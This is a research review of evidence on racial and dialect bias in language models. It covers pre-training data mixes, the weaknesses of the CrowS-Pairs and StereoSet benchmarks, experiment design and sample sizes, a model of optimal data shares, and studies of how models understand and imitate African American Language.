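Removing Reddit from the Dolma corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar benchmark. The race scores moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks, so whether removing Reddit appears to reduce racial bias depends on which one a developer uses.

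Blending Dolma with DCLM-Baseline also gave no simple pattern. The table shows overall scores across all types of bias.

| Share from DCLM-Baseline (%) | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| 25 | 57.7 | 61.8 |
| 50 | 58.6 | 61.4 |
| 75 | 58.6 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 59.2 | 61.9 |

On StereoSet, the mix that was three-quarters DCLM-Baseline scored as more biased than either corpus alone. Each score has a margin of error of more than 2 points, so the difference may be noise. If it is real, a developer cannot predict the bias of a mix by averaging the biases of its parts. On CrowS-Pairs, the scores rose steadily.

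Quality filters had equally unpredictable effects. Keeping only the top 10 per cent of documents by one classifier's score raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

Deas and colleagues estimate that African American Language (AAL) is more than 100 times as common in Dolma as in FineWeb-Edu, yet the models trained on the two corpora scored 56.2 and 57.2 on the CrowS-Pairs bias benchmark. AAL is rare in both corpora, and they differ in many other ways, so these scores are weak evidence of what would happen if AAL made up 13 per cent of the text.

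Chance could explain much of the variation in the race scores. The study also included ten copies of a smaller model, Pythia 410M, that differed only in their random seeds. On the race items in CrowS-Pairs, scores varied about as much across these ten copies (standard deviation 2.25 points) as across the 25 data mixes (2.28). On StereoSet's race items, the standard deviation was 1.10 points across seeds and 1.76 across mixes, so the choice of data probably had some effect there. Larger models may also vary less between seeds than Pythia 410M does.

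The same variation makes FairBERTa's worse CrowS-Pairs result for race hard to interpret, because a gap of 3.7 points between two models is well within the range that different seeds can produce.

### What survives post-training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* suggests that post-training mostly doesn't remove racial bias, so the contents of the pre-training corpus may still matter. In three families of small models, the preference for stereotyped sentences about race fell only slightly after post-training. For other types of bias, this preference rose in some families and fell in others.

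The researchers also added random noise to a model's internal representation of the group word, which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original activity at one place in the network at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. Activity copied from the model before post-training restored about as much of the preference as the model's own activity did, so post-training had left the associations largely intact.

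They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. That goes further than their evidence, because they measured the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, not what it does for a user. Post-training can change decisions and written answers a great deal. Gao and colleagues credit it with reversing the racial gap in hiring tests, and Thaler and colleagues found far more women in the texts of a post-trained model than in those of its base model. Both findings are compatible with associations persisting inside the model. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's score on an internal measure of bias changed while its behaviour in applications stayed the same.

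Bias after post-training seems to depend heavily on what the training rewards. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning for following instructions leaves existing bias in place on public benchmarks. Its new method used about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed in demographic details, labelled by whether those details should affect a correct answer. Where they should not, the method pushed the expected rewards for the two prompts towards equality. The models became more consistent between groups and maintained the quality of their answers. The method is a direct alternative to resampling and needs no race labels on the pre-training corpus.

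*Aligning to What?* (2025) varied the share of a dialect in post-training. It used preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers, and compared training on AAL alone with training on a mixture of AAL and Standard American English. The biases from pre-training largely persisted in both cases. The model trained only on AAL shifted its associations slightly more towards AAL speakers, and the researchers think longer training might shift them further. Since training on AAL alone had so little effect at this stage, a modest quota of AAL in the preference data is unlikely to do much. The result does not show what the same text would do in pre-training, when the associations first form.

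### Two weak benchmarks

Much of this evidence depends on the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet benchmarks, which both have serious faults. CrowS-Pairs compares sentences that apply the same description to different groups, such as being bad at driving, while StereoSet's main test compares different descriptions of the same group.

Many items in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet do not test what they are supposed to. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked samples of 100 items for problems such as spelling mistakes, groups that nobody stereotypes and sentences that are simply true. Only 3 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs items had none of these problems. For StereoSet, the figure was 6 per cent in the test that changes a word and 0 per cent in the test that changes the following sentence.

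The item in the paper's title is meant to measure a racial stereotype. It begins with someone who likes Norwegian salmon, with "Norwegian" misspelt, and asks whether an exchange student is more likely to be a star of the school's art shows or its football team. It isn't clear what either answer would show about race. Another item, from CrowS-Pairs, contrasts a claim that Black people will steal anything with a claim that they won't. A model could prefer one sentence because of how people use the word "anything".

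*CrowS-Pairs* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, described it as substantially more reliable than StereoSet because 80 per cent of its sampled items passed a check by crowdworkers, compared with 62 per cent of StereoSet's. The crowdworkers judged whether each pair reflected a stereotype, but a pair can reflect a stereotype and still be a poor test. The study of 25 data mixes used a later version of CrowS-Pairs that corrects some of the items.

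StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also agree poorly with each other. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) compared the gender scores of a range of models on the two benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.33, which was not statistically significant. StereoSet's gender items are mostly about personality, while those in CrowS-Pairs are mostly about behaviour. After the researchers repaired the items and balanced the types of stereotype, the correlation rose to 0.67. Nobody seems to have done the same for the race items, which may be just as mismatched.

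A score of 50 is not good evidence that a model is unbiased. Before training, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 53 per cent of the race pairs, while the fully trained Pythia 410M models averaged 49 per cent. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the trained models were less racially biased than an untrained one, which is hard to believe. A model could also score 50 by strongly favouring the stereotype in half of the pairs and strongly rejecting it in the other half.

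The result of a bias test can depend on small changes in wording, so *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) recommends testing each stereotype with several paraphrases and several alternative descriptions instead of a single pair of sentences. Using this method, the researchers found that instruction-tuned models were not consistently less biased than other models.

Question-based tests don't always reveal a model's bias. BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, includes questions such as which of two people failed a class when the text doesn't say. The smaller OLMo models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question. Since the stereotyped answer appears under each letter about equally often, these models looked almost unbiased on BBQ even when they showed bias on other tests.

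### What a fair test would need

A fair test has to train enough models to separate the effect of the data from chance. If each arm of the experiment has $n$ training runs with different seeds, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. The ten Pythia models had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs as a whole. To detect a change of 2 points, the formula gives

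$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times 1.21^2}{2^2} \approx 5.7$$

So each arm needs about six runs. For the race items alone, the number is quite different:

| Score | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Runs per arm to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all items | 1.21 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race items | 2.25 | 20 |
| StereoSet, all items | 0.84 | 3 |
| StereoSet, race items | 1.10 | 5 |

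These numbers are rough because ten models are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The estimate is 1.21, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2, which would mean between 3 and 20 runs. Very small experiments also need one or two more runs than the formula gives. Even so, one run per data mix is clearly too few. With only one run of each mix, two models would have to differ by more than 6 points on the CrowS-Pairs race items before chance became an unlikely explanation.

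The choice of arms matters as much as the number of runs. A test of whether racial quotas reduce stereotypes would label documents by the people they mention and train models on four versions of the same corpus:

- a random sample
- a sample with equal or proportional shares for each racial group
- a placebo sample, made by shuffling the race labels among documents of similar length from the same source and then applying the same quotas
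- a sample weighted by both group and content, so that no group appears more often than another with words about crime, for example.

The placebo would repeat and discard as much text as the racial quota does, without changing the racial balance. If both lowered the bias score equally, the cause would be the repetition or the lost text. Comparing quotas with content weighting would show whether group counts still matter once a developer can control associations directly. Every model should train on the same number of tokens, and no document should appear more than 15 or 20 times, because memorisation could hide the other effects.

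The researchers would also need to choose one main outcome in advance. Otherwise, if two benchmarks moved in opposite directions, they could report only the more favorable one. The test should measure stereotyped associations, decisions and quality of service, since these are separate problems, using names in some prompts and dialect in others. The researchers should run it before and after an identical round of post-training.

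The prompts also need a control, because changing a patient's race changes the wording, and any change of wording may affect a model's output. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested this with 50 medical cases about pain treatment. GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, appeared less likely to recommend treatment for Asian patients than for White ones when the researchers compared the change of race with one fixed control sentence. The effect disappeared when they compared it with paraphrases that altered the text by the same amount. The same method found a very strong link between gender and occupation, so it can detect large biases.

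Such an experiment would be affordable, at about $240,000 for twenty runs in each of four arms, plus labelling, staff and post-training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so each run of a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens needs about 1,000 processor-hours, or roughly $3,000 at $3 an hour. The result might not hold for much larger models, but it would be the first direct evidence about race.

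The announced project closest to this question is at Purdue University. CERIAS's *The Role of Data Selection on the Fairness of Large Language Models* describes a plan to build controlled pre-training corpora with different demographic properties and train the same BERT-style model on each. Romila Pradhan, who leads the project, and her student Harshita Rathee will measure fairness after pre-training and again after training for a specific task. The plan does not list race among these properties, and the project has not announced any results.

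## When does a group benefit from more of its own text?

More text from a group should help most when a model has little of it and cannot learn the same things from other people's writing. Benefit here means accuracy, or how well the model understands and serves people who write as the group does. Nobody appears to have measured how adding more African American Language (AAL) to a pre-training corpus changes a language model's accuracy in AAL, so the evidence comes from a general formula, classifiers and other varieties of English.

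### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled a group's average error as the sum of three parts:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$, and $n$ is the number from all groups together. The own-group part, $\sigma_g^2 n_g^{-p}$, falls only with more examples from group $g$, while the shared part, $\tau_g^2 n^{-q}$, falls with more examples from any group. The constants $\sigma_g$ and $\tau_g$ set the sizes of these two parts, and $p$ and $q$ set how fast they shrink. If $p$ is 0.5, a group needs four times as many examples to halve its own-group part. The floor, $\delta_g$, is error that no amount of data removes.

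For someone who asks a chatbot a tax question in AAL, the shared part would cover the tax rules, which the model can learn from text in any dialect. The own-group part would cover the habitual "be", which the model does not learn from standard English text. If dialect made no difference to a task, $\sigma_g$ would be zero and changing the groups' shares would achieve nothing.

### The best share for a small group

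Suppose a developer can train on $n$ examples and wants the lowest average error across a population in which group $g$ has share $\gamma_g$. The developer chooses each group's share of the training data, $\alpha_g$. The shared part and the floor stay the same whatever the mix, so the developer only has to minimise

$$\sum_g \gamma_g\, \sigma_g^2\, (\alpha_g n)^{-p}$$

At the best mix, moving a few examples from one group to another no longer lowers the average. The benefit of a little more text, which is proportional to $\gamma_g \sigma_g^2 \alpha_g^{-(p+1)}$, must therefore be the same for every group. Solving for the shares gives

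$$\alpha_g = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

If $\sigma_g$ is the same for all groups, each group's best share is proportional to its population share raised to the power $1/(p+1)$. A $p$ close to 0 gives proportional allocation, a $p$ of 1 gives the square-root rule from survey statistics, and a very large $p$ gives nearly equal allocation.

Suppose two groups make up 13 and 87 per cent of the population, with invented constants where $p$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_g$ is the same for both. Raising the population shares to the power 2/3 gives 0.257 and 0.911, so the smaller group should supply 0.257 ÷ 1.168, or 22 per cent of the text, which is well above its population share but well below half.

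The next table shows the own-group part of the error for several mixes. A group that supplied all the text would have a value of 1.

| Smaller group's share of the text (%) | Smaller group's error | Larger group's error | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 35.4 | 1.00 | 5.47 |
| 13 | 2.77 | 1.07 | 1.29 |
| 22 | 2.13 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Almost all the gain comes from reaching proportional allocation. Raising AAL's share of the training text from 0.08 per cent, roughly its share of the C4 corpus, to 13 per cent cuts the average error by three-quarters. Raising it further to 22 per cent cuts the average error by only another 2 per cent. Equal allocation gives a higher average error than proportional allocation but halves the smaller group's error, so a developer who cares most about the worst-served group might still choose it.

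The best share also depends on how hard each group's text is to learn from. Doubling $\sigma_g^2$ for the smaller group would raise its best share to 31 per cent, and halving it would lower the share to 15 per cent.

The formula assumes every example is new. AAL is so scarce in web corpora that a developer would have to reach these shares largely by repeating text, which adds much less than the formula predicts. Rolf and colleagues also compared giving a small group's examples more weight with starting with a better-balanced training set. Weighting helped most when the group's share was tiny, but it helped less than a better balance would have, and it increased the error on a set of book reviews.

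### Can a developer estimate the right share?

Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets, including photographs of skin lesions, book reviews and records of online students. They split each dataset into two groups, but never by race. They trained no large language models. The fitted values of $p$ ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. For reviews of history books, $p$ was 0.074, so halving the own-group part would take nearly 12,000 times as many reviews.

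They warn against treating these estimates as prescriptions. In one of their own tests, they applied the formula to pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to choose a mix of two genres for a new set of 40,000, aiming for the lowest error in the worse-served genre. Over ten random pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent. The formula is a good reason to give small groups more than their population share, but developers cannot rely on it to set an exact figure, such as 22 per cent AAL.

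### When balance makes little difference

Some groups gain almost nothing from more of their own data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested this with classifiers for handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and toxic online comments. For each way of splitting a dataset into two groups, they fine-tuned a classifier on 11 mixes of the same size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy.

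The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy for a group is about 14 percentage points higher when the group supplies all the fine-tuning data than when it supplies none. For White and non-White patients in the X-ray data, the slope was −0.003, which is effectively zero. For comments grouped by whether they mentioned race, it was 0.037 when the researchers retrained the whole classifier and 0.004 when they retrained only its last layer. Because this grouping is based on a comment's content, it does not show what happens with an author's race or dialect.

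Alloula and colleagues explain the differences with the latent separation hypothesis. A classifier converts each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before predicting a label. If inputs with the same correct answer have similar representations in both groups, what the classifier learns from one group carries over to the other. Otherwise, it needs examples from both.

Their digit classifier, for example, which labels digits as odd or even, worked equally well on red digits whether or not the fine-tuning data included any, because colour has no bearing on whether a digit is odd or even. But when the data left out the higher digits, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply.

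They also prove a limited version of the hypothesis. They measure separation by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose the distance between the groups' representations is at most $\varepsilon$ for each correct answer. If two classifiers learn from differently balanced data, their accuracies on group $a$ satisfy

$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

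where $\text{Acc}'$ and $\text{Acc}''$ are the two classifiers' overall accuracies. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the overall accuracies are 1 point apart, the accuracies for either group can differ by at most 5 points.

The theorem assumes a classifier with two possible answers, a pre-trained network in which only the last layer is retrained, training sets that differ only in the groups' shares, and the same test population for both classifiers. It proves that balance matters little when groups overlap. Only experiments support the claim that balance matters when groups are far apart. In those experiments, more separated groups tended to be more sensitive to balance, even when the researchers retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch.

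The support is weakest for text. In the comment data, sensitivity to balance also correlated strongly with how accurate the classifier already was on each group (0.93) and with how unevenly the group's comments divided into toxic and harmless (−0.95). Either factor could also explain the sensitivity, and with only six ways of splitting the comments, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

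Alloula and colleagues leave the mixing of data for large language models to future work. They found that the slopes were about twice as steep where a group supplied less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the data. This would matter for AAL if it carried over to language models, because AAL's share of web corpora is far below 10 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that language models represent AAL and standard English differently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared six open-weight models' internal activity on tweets in AAL and on standard English translations of the same tweets. Adding the average difference to the activity in four layers of a model made it more likely to continue AAL text in AAL. But the theorem concerns how much the two dialects overlap among texts with the same correct answer, which nobody appears to have measured.

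### How well models handle AAL

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, the best-known test of understanding. The researchers paid 13 AAL speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. GPT-4o solved 83.2 per cent of the standard versions and 71.6 per cent of the AAL versions. Most of that gap came from planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3 to 31.2 per cent. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the overall gap to about 4 points.

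The gap for the leading models has barely changed in the two years since these models came out. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 89.2 per cent in standard English and 86.6 in AAL, a gap of 2.6 points. Yang measured a gap of 3 points for GPT-5.5 on similar problems in 2026.

Lin and colleagues also used rules to insert AAL grammar into the standard problems. This lowered scores less than the human rewriting did, so part of the difficulty seems to lie in phrasing and conversational habits. If a developer filled an AAL quota with text converted by grammar rules, the text would lack those features.

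Gaps also appear outside reasoning tests. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, models gave the AAL and standard versions of a tweet different sentiment labels in 15 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Imperfect translation explains some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. For Gemma 3, agreement rose only from 84.9 to 86.6 per cent when the researchers kept just the pairs that passed translation checks.

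*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, with 720 prompts in standard English and five other varieties, including AAL. Rufus gave worse answers in the other varieties, and typing errors widened the gap. On a jacket's product page, it answered correctly when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" When the question began "this here jacket" and left out "is", it replied with links to other jackets.

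### What happened when researchers added dialect text

The closest test of the remedy added other varieties of English. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued the pre-training of three small models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary standard English instructions. The table shows the models' scores on language tasks converted into AAL by rule, and how far those scores fell below their scores on the standard English versions.

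| Model | AAL score at start | After dialect text | After fine-tuning | Gap at start | After dialect text | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 12.3 | 8.8 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

After training on the dialect text, all three models scored lower in AAL, so an AAL speaker would have been worse off. The gap with standard English narrowed only because scores in standard English fell further. Compared with their starting scores in AAL, after fine-tuning Qwen was well above, Llama was about the same, and Gemma was 9 points lower.

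It is unclear how much the dialects contributed to these results. Painter and colleagues report no control model trained on the same amount of extra standard English, so the early losses may come from further training on a small corpus. They also cite a more encouraging result by Khan and colleagues, who narrowed a model's gap in Québec French through continued pre-training with little loss on other tests.

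A model may not need more AAL text to write in the dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, adjusting models' internal activity matched their choices to the user's dialect about twice as well as the best of the alternatives, which included fine-tuning. The adjustment adds no new text, so the models must already have learned a good deal of AAL. However, the study tested which continuation a model prefers, and a model can prefer the right dialect but still misunderstand a question.

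The kind of AAL text matters as well as the amount. Deas and colleagues found that some common features of the dialect hardly appear in C4, such as the inverted negative ("don't nobody know") and the plural without "s". Repeating C4's AAL documents would enlarge the AAL stratum, but these features would stay just as rare within it.

### Being understood without being answered in AAL

A model can understand AAL better without writing it, and many African American users would rather it didn't write AAL, at least by default. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety a model should use in seven situations, such as customer service, email and text messages. Most answers favoured mainstream English or an option to switch. Participants preferred mainstream English for email and were more open to automatic adaptation in text messages.

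In Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues' *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), 13 Black Americans discussed and used writing tools such as ChatGPT and Google Docs. They found it hurtful when the tools failed to recognise common names and expressions, but were uncomfortable when the tools imitated AAL. The sample was small, and ten participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so it may not represent people who use AAL more often in writing.

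*Finding A Voice* (Finch et al., 2025) found that text chatbots gained nothing by writing in AAL, but users preferred an African American voice when the chatbot spoke. Participants in the text tests rated other people's conversations, so they might have reacted differently in their own.

Poor imitation does not fully explain these preferences. In Sandoval and colleagues' study, 228 Black Americans judged AAL written by three models that had been given real examples to follow, and on average found it about as authentic as transcripts of real speech. On a scale from −2 to 2 for containing AAL features, they rated GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews 1.18 and the speakers' actual words 0.18, so the model may have overdone the dialect. They also judged Llama 3's imitations of tweets slightly mocking.

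Without such prompting, models tend to use little AAL. De Timmerman and colleagues had three model configurations write the next turn in interviews with AAL speakers, using prompts that did not mention dialect. Only 5.0 to 7.5 per cent of the generated turns contained any of five AAL features, compared with 14 per cent of the real ones. Gemini with step-by-step reasoning was the best at detecting the features but used them least.

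De Timmerman and colleagues see this as a failure to accommodate AAL speakers and propose changing the training data. The surveys suggest that a chatbot that replies in standard English by default, with an option to switch, would suit many users. Autocomplete is different because it finishes the user's own sentence. If someone types "I ain't doing no dishes" and the tool continues in standard English, it changes how that person sounds.
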